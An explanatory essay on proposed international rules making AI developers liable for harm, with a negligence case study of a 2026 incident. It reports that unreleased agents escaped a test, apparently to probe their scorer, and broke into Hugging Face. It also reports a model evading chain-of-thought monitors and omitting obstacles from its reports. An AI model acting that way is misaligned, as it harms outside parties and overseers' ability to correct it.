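# International rules on the responsibility of developers of robots and expert machines in a technological singularity

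## What the proposal says and the legal terms it uses

Some lawyers and campaigners want international rules that make the developers of advanced machines responsible for the harm those machines do. The machines range from factory robots and armed drones to computer programs that write other programs. Victims now rely mostly on national law, which differs between countries, but a program running in one country can do damage in another within seconds. The most ambitious and most contested part of the proposal concerns a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress accelerates beyond human control or prediction.

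The proposal has no single author or agreed draft, but it has three parts. States would accept binding rules on building and running robots and expert machines. Courts or tribunals would apply those rules in judgments that the losing party must obey. The developer would be the responsible party, meaning the company, institute or state body that designs and trains a machine, not the business that deploys it or the person who uses it.

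The Canadian lawyers Castel and Castel, in *The Road to Artificial Super-Intelligence*, called for international rules on machines more intelligent than people. The campaign group Human Rights Watch came to the subject through weapons, and in *Mind the Gap* (2015) asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the military commander or the robot itself would end up in court. The robot is already ruled out because, as Gervais (2021) points out in *Towards an effective transnational regulation of AI*, a machine has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties and so to sue and be sued. The law can therefore control a machine only through the people and companies that make, own or use it.

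### The singularity and the dispute over it

Two writers gave the idea of a technological singularity its present form, and they made different claims. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

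The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* that greater-than-human intelligence would end the human era, and that nobody living before the change could foresee life after it. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Good described a mechanism, machines improving themselves, and Vinge described a limit on human foresight and control. Either could occur without the other, since people might stay in charge while progress becomes very fast, or lose control of a machine that never improves itself. Vinge's claim is harder for the law to handle because judges usually ask what a defendant could have foreseen or prevented.

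Whether Good's mechanism would lead to runaway growth depends on how much further improvement each gain produces. Suppose a gain of 1 in a machine's ability lets it produce a further gain of r, which in turn produces r², and so on. The total gain is 1 + r + r² + r³ + … If r is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is one half. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

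Sceptics expect r to fall because the easy improvements come first. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that progress in a technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, steep at first and then flat. Jeff Hawkins, a computer designer, holds that physical limits on computers' size and speed would stop the process in any case. In a 2017 survey, which predates today's systems, 29% of authors from two leading machine-learning conferences thought the explosion argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, but described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is a looser idea than Vinge's.

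### AI research by AI in late 2026

Engineers now call Good's loop recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", but adds, "We are not there yet". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes the gain in productivity as unclear.

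OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with two new models on 17 November, rates one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, as "High" for AI self-improvement. According to the passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, no earlier model that OpenAI released to the public had reached that threshold. The scale is OpenAI's own, and a "High" rating does not mean that the model can build its successor alone.

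The fullest outside examination comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the processing power used to make a model) as the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but called this figure very uncertain.

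People still ran the research and used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, most of the individual gain would not have shown up in the company's rate of progress.

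METR acknowledges weaknesses in the report. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. However, further automation could make the estimate too low. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that full disclosure would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

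That secrecy matters to anyone writing or applying rules. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. He estimates, by a naive extrapolation, that full recursive self-improvement is less than a year away.

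The research literature gives less support to that extrapolation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, finds systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next change. It does not find that existing studies establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. One experiment this year slightly raised a mid-sized language model's test results over four cycles. In UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, Peter Bentley of University College London doubts that such work leads to the full loop, because programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades and autonomous research, with tests in real-world conditions, is far harder. METR's doubling does not measure r for machines working alone, because people were involved in every cycle.

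### Expert machines and degrees of lost control

The proposal does not depend on a singularity, because less advanced machines can also injure people. An expert machine is a robot or program that performs a specialist task at least as well as human experts. The definition covers a chess program and would cover a surgical robot that operated as well as a good surgeon. A machine can be skilled at its task and still perform poorly outside it or behave in ways its operators cannot predict.

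Several parties may build and operate one such machine. A developer trains the control software, a manufacturer builds the arm, a factory installs it and a worker sets its daily targets. Sometimes one company does all of this. When the roles are split, a rule aimed at developers shifts responsibility from the party nearest the accident to the one that knows the design best.

Loss of control is a situation in which no person can reliably direct, correct or stop a machine. A machine that does something its developer neither intended nor expected is not out of control if people can still stop and change it. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models formed groups of hundreds of software agents, left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Altman called it a real safety accident that should not have happened, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει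 το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026). OpenAI then interrupted part of the training of its next model. The company had failed to foresee the attack, but it could still act and could have obeyed a court order to stop.

A machine that resists correction is a harder case. It works against efforts to retrain, restrict or switch it off, for example by concealment, even if its developer prevails in the end. An order to the developer may succeed or fail, and the developer may not know which. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to thezvi's account of the system card. Neither finding shows the model resisting correction, but both behaviours can hide faults that people would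 need to see in order to correct.

A machine that nobody can stop remains hypothetical. Castel and Castel imagine one that breaks out of an isolated computer and spreads across the internet. Gervais considers the usual remedy, a "kill switch" that interrupts the machine's processes, necessary but far from sufficient. Once no switch works, ordering anyone to stop the machine is useless. Courts can still punish someone or order them to pay compensation, as long as the courts function and a defendant exists.

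### How international law binds

International law has no parliament to make its rules. They come mainly from treaties, custom and general principles of law, all listed in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the court in The Hague that hears disputes between states. A treaty is a written agreement between states. Custom is what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. General principles are rules common to national legal systems, such as the rule that the parties cannot reopen a case after a final judgment.

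Most of these rules depend on states' consent. A state usually joins a treaty by signing and then ratifying it, and a treaty imposes no duties on a state that has not joined unless that state agrees. Castel and Castel give the example of the Statute of the International Criminal Court, which does not bind the United States, China or Russia because they are not parties. Custom depends less on express consent, and it binds even states that never signed anything, except those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. A few fundamental prohibitions, such as those on genocide and torture, bind every state whether or not it consents.

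States have almost no practice in dealing with machines beyond anyone's control, so a customary rule specific to them is unlikely to have formed. New duties for developers would therefore need a treaty, or a court willing to extend an older, more general rule.

Even a treaty would not normally bind developers directly. States promise one another to adopt a rule, and each then uses its own laws and courts to impose it on the companies under its jurisdiction. A developer may be unaffected if its country never joined the treaty, or joined but passed no law to implement it.

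A voluntary code is easier to agree on than binding rules, but also easier to abandon. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Trump's administration has instead encouraged companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat. A laboratory that supports such a call and later speeds up again may damage its reputation, but that alone breaks no treaty or law. Voluntary standards can gain legal weight later, because judges often look to an industry's accepted practice when they decide whether a defendant was careless.

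A state that breaks a treaty, by contrast, commits a legal wrong, and the injured parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage. But there may be no court with the power to hear their case, so a "binding" rule creates a legal duty without guaranteeing enforcement.

### Who answers, and to whom

The word "responsibility" covers three separate things in law, and the example of a simple accident shows how they differ. A factory stands in country A, a few metres from the border with country B. One of its robots throws a steel casting over the fence and breaks the leg of a woman in B.

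A woman injured by a factory robot may seek compensation for her medical bills and lost wages. Her claim concerns liability, a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise make it good. A person or company can be liable even if nobody committed a crime. She may sue the factory owner, the developer of the robot's software, or both. In many legal systems she must show that the defendant was careless, unless strict liability applies.

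Suppose next that an engineer had switched off the robot's safety stop to speed up the line. A prosecutor may charge him, and his criminal responsibility then depends on his own conduct and, for most serious offences, on his state of mind. If he is convicted, he is punished. Some countries also convict companies, but the International Criminal Court tries only natural persons, and only for the gravest crimes, so it would never hear a case about this accident. Convicting the robot would achieve nothing either. Gaeta, in *Robots and criminal responsibility*, explains that machines are unsuitable for punishment mainly because they are not morally responsible agents.

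Country B may also have a complaint against country A. State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for its own breach of an international obligation. A is not responsible merely because the factory is on its soil. If A's army operated the robot, the law would treat the throw as A's own act, which lawyers call attribution. If a private company operated it, B would have to show some failure by A itself, such as inspectors who knew that castings were landing across the border and did nothing. A would then owe reparation to B, and the woman would depend on her government to pursue the claim and pass on the money.

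The same broken leg can lead to all of these proceedings, and the result of one does not decide the others. Castel and Castel note that the Statute of the International Criminal Court expressly provides that its rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states. Ordinarily, only liability falls on the company that developed the machine. A criminal court may convict the people who work there, and state responsibility falls on the government.

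This case is easy because of the engineer. Suppose instead that no engineer was involved, the factory set only a target of castings per hour, and the software found by trial and error that throwing was the quickest method. Gervais distinguishes this kind of harm, where people choose the end and the machine largely selects the means, from harm that people programmed, by design or by mistake. In this version, no one has a guilty mind, carelessness is hard to prove, and A's inspectors had no warning. Lawyers and philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the usual conditions of blame.

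## The argument for international rules on developers

Campaigners for international rules want to close the responsibility gap by moving the legal duty to an earlier point. If nobody can fix the blame after the casting has broken the woman's leg, states can still tell the developer beforehand what it must test, install and report. No single text sets out the whole case, but most versions rest on the same steps:

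1. The harm that advanced machines do crosses borders.
2. National law leaves gaps and rewards developers who move to lax states.
3. Developers are better placed than anyone else to prevent the harm.
4. Remedies may come too late once people have lost control of a machine.
5. States should therefore bind developers by common rules beforehand.

If harm crosses borders and developers can move to states with lax rules, the rules have to be international. If developers are best placed to prevent the harm, the rules should bind them rather than their customers. If remedies after an accident would come too late, the rules must apply beforehand. Someone who rejects one of these premises can keep the others and arrive at a different proposal, such as national rules or duties on the businesses that use the machines.

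### Harm across borders

Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, bases its case for an international AI organisation on the premise that AI can cause harm across borders. Its example is a language model from Silicon Valley that people in Nairobi can start using within seconds. This shows that the product crosses borders, as cars do. To support the premise, the example would also have to show that harm starting in one country hurts people in another.

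The well-known attack on Hugging Face is limited evidence for international rules, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States and American law could deal with most of the dispute. In a better example, Anthropic reported that a group it assessed as Chinese state-sponsored had used Anthropic's Claude Code program to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The Chinese government rejected the accusation. Soumya Awasthi of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues in the Hindustan Times that such cases end in accusation and denial because states have no common standards of evidence. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised fake images for users in many countries.

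In the espionage and Grok cases, though, people chose to cause harm and used a machine to do it. Cross-border harm from a machine beyond anyone's control is still a prediction, but a plausible one, because a program that copies itself over a network can cross borders. Other expert machines will mostly cause harm within one country. If a surgical robot cuts the wrong artery, for example, the injury happens in the hospital, and an international rule would add little to that country's own law.

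### Gaps and lax states

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain in the law of liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. A parliament can fill a gap in its own country's law, so such gaps alone do not call for a treaty. The Grok case exposed a problem that no parliament can solve alone. According to an article in the online law journal Just Security, each government acted on its own timetable and under its own powers, and none could act for the others. Grok could therefore keep producing the images in some countries. The only rapid channel that came close to allowing a joint response was the round-the-clock network of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, but it serves only the treaty's members and only for police work.

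There is less evidence for the claim about lax states. Gervais warns that a country with comparatively strict rules may disadvantage itself. Awasthi illustrates this with an incident from the July attack. Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American laboratory, but the model's safety guardrails got in the way, so it switched to an open-source Chinese model. However, this was a customer switching models rather than a developer relocating, and the American guardrails may have owed more to company policy than to law. The leading developers would find it hard to move because they depend on huge data centres and scarce chips.

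Governments may hesitate to regulate for fear that their own companies will fall behind. This competitive pressure probably affects governments more than companies, though companies feel it too. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes Amodei's warning in September about a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Common rules would make participating governments less afraid of falling behind one another, but they could still fear falling behind states that stay out.

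### Why developers

Gervais would place duties on the people who write a machine's code, because the law can reach the machine only through people. Every AI machine and every copy of it would need a kill switch that the machine cannot detect or disable. Programmers would have to build ethical rules into the code, and those who carelessly ignored the norms of their field could be liable. Similar rules would cover the people who choose the training data. The law would ban a use of AI or limit the machine's autonomy where the risks clearly outweigh the benefits. An insurance scheme would pay the victims when no court could fairly hold anyone liable.

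Some of these duties fall on people other than developers. Gervais suggests that users should have to install updates, for example as a condition of insuring a self-driving car.

The July attack supports the premise in one respect, because OpenAI had trained the models and ran the test from which they escaped. But Hugging Face detected the break-in first and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI connected it with the test. A developer's advantage can disappear quickly with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. The developer can test, restrict or withhold such a model before release, but afterwards users can alter their copies and the developer cannot recall them.

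Developers may be better placed than anyone else to prevent harm, yet unable to prevent all of it. Gervais cites Stuart Russell's view that people may find it impossible to anticipate every disastrous method a machine could choose. If so, developers could not obey a rule to prevent all harm, but they could obey one that required them to run certain tests, limit what a machine can reach and keep records. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) maintains that outsiders can verify and audit such limits on the most advanced models.

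### When remedies come too late

Gervais observes that a kill switch cannot repair harm already done, and that many copies of a machine may be spread across a wide network. A catastrophe may also cost more than any developer owns, which limits compensation.

The attack on Hugging Face was not a disaster of that kind, since the developer could still act and the victim could still sue. For accidents on the scale of this attack, compensation afterwards has an advantage over a duty to test beforehand. Developers pay compensation only when harm has occurred, but a duty to test burdens all of them, including those whose machines would never have hurt anyone.

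The premise therefore supports advance rules for machines that could do irreparable harm, and someone has to decide which machines those are. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes a method that Amodei proposed in June 2026. Independent assessors would examine models above a certain amount of computing power for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and for automated research that could make those dangers grow faster. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Computing power is only a rough sign of danger, so any such threshold would include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

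Amodei's later call for a slowdown, on 12 September, prompted the international lawyers Koh and Walton (2026) to argue, in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, that the warnings from technology leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Koh is a professor at Yale and was the State Department's Legal Adviser from 2009 to 2013. The warnings deserve some weight, because people who sell a product usually have reason to play down its dangers. But technology leaders may also have reason to want limits on their rivals. According to Awasthi, Beijing dismissed Amodei's call as an attempt to hold China back.

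An urgent effort could still take several forms. Koh also belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers who publish statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations. More than 100 specialists signed each statement, and Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group plans to address AI. Such statements are not legally binding, though judges may find them persuasive. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) accepts that governing AI internationally may be desirable but questions whether international law is the right means.

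### Castel and Castel on a shared and licensed technology

Castel and Castel have no such doubt about international law, and they proposed going further than common rules. They approached superintelligence through the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2014 and 2015 the members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held expert meetings in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. The 2015 meeting agreed only to keep working towards a definite commitment that the use of such weapons requires meaningful human control. The Castels wanted people to keep control at all times, but they doubted that states would agree unanimously on a ban or that inspectors could enforce one, since an engineer with a personal computer could write the software in secret. The talks went on for another decade, and Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* discusses a recent setback in efforts to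 negotiate a binding treaty.

The Castels also thought a ban on creating superintelligent machines was unlikely. They argued from history that trying to control a technology by blocking research is futile. They expected the United States, China and Russia to want such machines for civilian work because of the economic advantage. A ban would also lose the benefits they saw in machines with widely shared human ideals, which might keep other dangerous technologies in check and create such abundance that nobody would have to work.

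Their reading of history is too sweeping. The weapons convention they discuss includes a protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used such lasers in war. But governments gave up little by renouncing them, whereas they expect a great deal from AI.

The Castels propose that all members of the United Nations do the research together instead of banning it. They point to the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Superintelligence affects the security of every country, and a joint project would reduce the danger of conflict between states with rival machines. The Castels admit that countries that are not allies can find it difficult to agree. The space station, for example, includes the United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and European countries, but not China. None of the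 three projects required a government to share something that it expected to make it stronger than its rivals.

The Castels based their proposal for the technology's legal status on the law of the sea. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the deep seabed beyond national waters is the common heritage of mankind, so no state or company may claim it. The Castels would treat superintelligence the same way. Public bodies and private companies could develop it for peaceful purposes and for everyone's benefit, but only with a licence and under the control of a new international authority.

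Tzimas, in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the “International Law Supremacy” Principle*, lists five elements of common heritage: nobody owns the resource, and the international community manages it; it is of interest to all peoples; all share in the economic benefit; all use must be peaceful; and research must be open to everyone. Tzimas concedes that AI, unlike the seabed and outer space, is not a place, but would apply the framework to machines on the way to full autonomy. Otherwise, he argues, companies would own inventions that their programming did not cause, and the pursuit of profit would govern a technology that matters to all of humankind.

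The comparison fails in two ways. Nobody made the seabed, whereas companies have paid for their models and would resist losing them. Open research also conflicts with safety, because anyone, including careless developers, can use a published method for building a dangerous machine. Anthropic used a similar argument to defend its redactions of the METR report.

The seabed rules also have a discouraging record. The United States objected to the mining provisions and has never joined the Convention, even though a 1994 agreement softened those provisions. In 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up their own permits for mining in international waters.

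Licensing does not require common ownership, however. Governments license privately owned airlines and nuclear power stations. The licence is the part of the Castels' plan that would bind developers, but they give it only one sentence. They do not say what conditions it would contain, who would inspect the laboratories, or what would happen to a developer who worked without one.

Their argument against a ban also counts against their own plan. They say it is inevitable that whatever can be done with AI will be done "by someone somewhere in the world", but whoever does it could work without a licence. Joint research partly solves this problem, because a state with a share in the project has less reason to build a rival in secret.

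The Castels also wanted safeguards inside the machines. They proposed programming in the values of the main human rights treaties and the first two of the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell a robot not to harm people and to obey them. They recognised that competing machines might contain conflicting values and might reject all of them.

### Gervais on common principles and national variety

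Gervais considers a single ethical code for every machine in the world neither achievable nor desirable. He would let countries experiment within shared principles, and he compares three ways to do this.

A group of like-minded countries could move fastest, starting from codes that governments have already drafted and spreading them through trade agreements. But the group could become a "country club" that writes the rules and lets other countries only accept or reject them. The World Trade Organization moves more slowly but includes poorer countries, and its diverse members once agreed on a single set of rules for intellectual property. However, its members mostly send trade experts, and Gervais doubts that a body devoted to freer trade would put ethics first. The United Nations could take a broader view of what AI is for. Whichever route states chose, an "observatory" would report on how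 each country applied the rules.

National flexibility can bring back the problem of lax states, since a government that wants to attract developers could interpret the shared principles leniently. *Global Minds, Local Governance* also combines international cooperation on the core issues with national flexibility on the rest. This division protects people abroad only if the core includes the rules on the most dangerous machines.

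### Three objections to a treaty

Critics of international rules can cite the Castels' own point that nobody can block research. The Castels' example is an engineer with a personal computer, but the most advanced AI in 2026 depends on large data centres. An article in the online magazine *Persuasion* argues that an industrial process of this size can be monitored. A draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlined in its *Summary* (2026), provides for verification between states that do not trust each other. The *Persuasion* article also warns that better algorithms and more efficient chips may bring the necessary resources below the level that anyone can monitor, possibly within a few years. Until then, a licensing authority would have to watch only the few organisations that can afford the largest machines, not every programmer.

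A harder objection is that the leading states will refuse such rules. At their summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue and an incident hotline but agreed on no common rules. Browne (2026), in *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, saw no prospect of an agreement like those on arms control, because China would regard it as containment. He recalled that when a tribunal in The Hague rejected China's claims in the South China Sea, the Chinese foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper". Prospect's *Europe must step up to defend the ICC* reports that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin have since jointly warned that international institutions "must not abuse their jurisdiction".

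Each government might refuse to restrain its developers even if all would gain from restraint. Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their developers or race. If both restrain them, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. To change the result, a treaty would need inspections and penalties that make racing alone worth less than 3.

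Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, in effect disputes the numbers by arguing that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If a race by either side would wipe out humanity, every outcome that includes a race is worth 0 to both, and nobody gains by racing. A treaty would then need much less enforcement, provided that leaders believed in the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to a book on superintelligence, accepts that a leader may not believe in it, and relies on an alliance of other powers to change that leader's incentives. This might work on a small country but would be far harder with the United States or China.

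States obey many rules that serve their interests. Goldston, in *Trump has made the case for International Law*, cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. But no government expected those chemicals to give it a lead over its rivals. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, expected no treaty from the September talks, though it saw concern on both sides about losing control of AI models. Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, suggests that emergency safeguards may be the minimum common ground. A hotline helps governments manage an accident but places no duty on developers. The objection is a good argument against a universal treaty in the near future, but it is weaker against rules that willing states adopt first.

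Critics also fear that early rules would lock in the wrong design. In response, Gervais points to patent law, which has barely changed in 200 years and has rested on a worldwide agreement since 1994. Courts have still adapted it to one new technology after another. He would write the AI rules in technologically neutral terms and let national courts interpret them. This approach suits a broad duty of care better than a safety test, which requires defining what to measure and what counts as a pass.

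Civil aviation offers a better model because the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization can revise technical standards without a new treaty. A state that cannot comply must report how its own practices differ. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a similar approach, with a general agreement, more detailed protocols and gradual improvements, perhaps starting with a core group of states. Speed remains a problem. UN Today notes that talks need consensus between competing states, while the technology advances in months.

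### A large market instead of a treaty

Some of this delay may be unnecessary, because a jurisdiction with a large market can bind foreign developers on its own. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test and secure the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

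These duties began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market were given two more years to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, examine a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

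An American developer that sells in Europe therefore has binding duties even though the United States has signed no treaty, and to that extent the objection is right. But the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and it excludes systems that serve only military or national security purposes. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and being tested. The Commission's powers are also only a few months old, so it is unclear whether it would force a leading American model off the market and accept a dispute with the US government.

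A developer can avoid a country's rules by staying out of its market, and will be tempted to if compliance costs more than the market is worth. If several countries acted together, the developer would have to give up a larger market. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions conditional market access by "middle powers" as an alternative to agreements between the states at the frontier of AI. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a detailed proposal of this kind by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the EU would admit a model to their combined markets only after mandatory testing and an independent audit. They would also pool money for safety research and share reports of incidents. LaForge and Orr want the group to have a common agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, and hope that its example will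 encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

The plan's main attraction is that it does not need the consent of the United States or China. Its members would still have to agree on the tests and keep requiring them, even when one member could get a new model sooner by waiving the conditions. Open-weight models would be difficult to keep out because anyone can download them. Control over market access would also give members little leverage over a developer that keeps its best model in the laboratory to design the next one, since it is not yet selling that model. The state where the laboratory is located would have to impose the rules.

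## Fault and causation when a machine acts beyond its developer's control

Until some state imposes such rules, anyone harmed by an advanced machine has to rely on older law. In most countries that means a claim for negligence (careless conduct that causes harm) or for a defective product. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* finds that ordinary negligence is the only form of liability that clearly applies to AI developers under American tort law, which compensates people for civil wrongs. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of both kinds of claim, because OpenAI did not intend it and has since published much of the evidence.

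### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, programs that work through a task in many steps without supervision, and tried to keep them off the internet. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its products have to measure the models' full ability. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, a research model that the company never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the behaviour back to May.

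| Date in 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training leave each other messages in a shared software store and eventually reach the internet through it. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to a test and advise that they need not stop it. |
| 5–7 July | The store has crashed, and staff discover that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, block the known flaws and resume testing on 7 July. |
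| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face. |
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. OpenAI links it to its own test on 20 July and says so publicly the next day. |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They copied four private code repositories and took passwords and some private data. They also used accounts belonging to customers of two other companies.

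METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the automatic scorer marked their work. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack lay outside their tasks but joined anyway. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and their remit excluded the events in training and OpenAI's response. The evidence that staff missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to exaggerate it.

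Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said his company would not take legal action for now, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* But he also called for changes in American law. If Hugging Face sued, it would have to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, foreseeable harm, causation and damage.

### Duty, and the kind of loss

A duty of care is usually easy to establish when someone suffers bodily injury, even if a criminal inflicted it. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 Florida case in which the court held that anyone who keeps anthrax must guard it against a thief who might kill with it. A laboratory with a dangerous AI model could owe a similar duty to guard it against theft.

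Hugging Face could have difficulty establishing a duty of care, because American negligence law recognises a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. The break-in injured nobody and, as far as published accounts show, destroyed no equipment. The company lost staff time, secrets and perhaps some customers' trust. A court might treat interference with the servers as property damage, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The difficulty comes from the type of loss, not the machine's autonomy. Few courts would hesitate to find a duty if the same agents had shut down a hospital's ventilators.

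Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Breaking into a computer fits that description. OpenAI had not released the research model, so a court would have to extend the rule to machines used internally, but the risk to outsiders is the same.

Employment law offers another possible basis for liability. eNCA notes that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. But an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and a machine with no legal duties cannot commit one. *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) adds that an employer is not liable for an employee who is off "on a frolic", such as a driver who takes the delivery van to visit a friend. This defence would probably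 fail for OpenAI, because its agents were still trying to pass the test. In an English case of 1862, a bus company had to pay after its driver blocked a rival's bus, even though he had acted against its orders.

Laws against hacking do not solve the problem either. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* explains that, under the main British offence, a prosecutor must prove that a person intended to gain unauthorised access. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. The law firm says the 1990 statute may not cover people who carelessly release a system that can do such damage.

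### Breach of the duty

A defendant breaches the duty by taking less than reasonable care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reduced this idea to a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose that pausing the tests would have cost OpenAI $300,000 and that an escape would cost outsiders $10 million. If the chance of an escape were 1%, the expected loss would be $100,000, and OpenAI could reasonably carry on. If the chance were 10%, the expected loss would be $1 million, and carrying on would be careless.

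The figures are invented, but they show why the warnings matter, since each warning was a reason to raise P. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several of them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

OpenAI's lawyers would answer that courts do not judge by hindsight. The staff who dealt with the alarm on 27 June saw activity inside the company's network, not an attack on anyone else. The managers responsible for incident detection and response did not yet understand what the agents' messages meant. This defence is fairly weak because a company cannot usually excuse itself by showing that one team failed to tell another. By 5 July, staff also knew that agents had taken control of the store.

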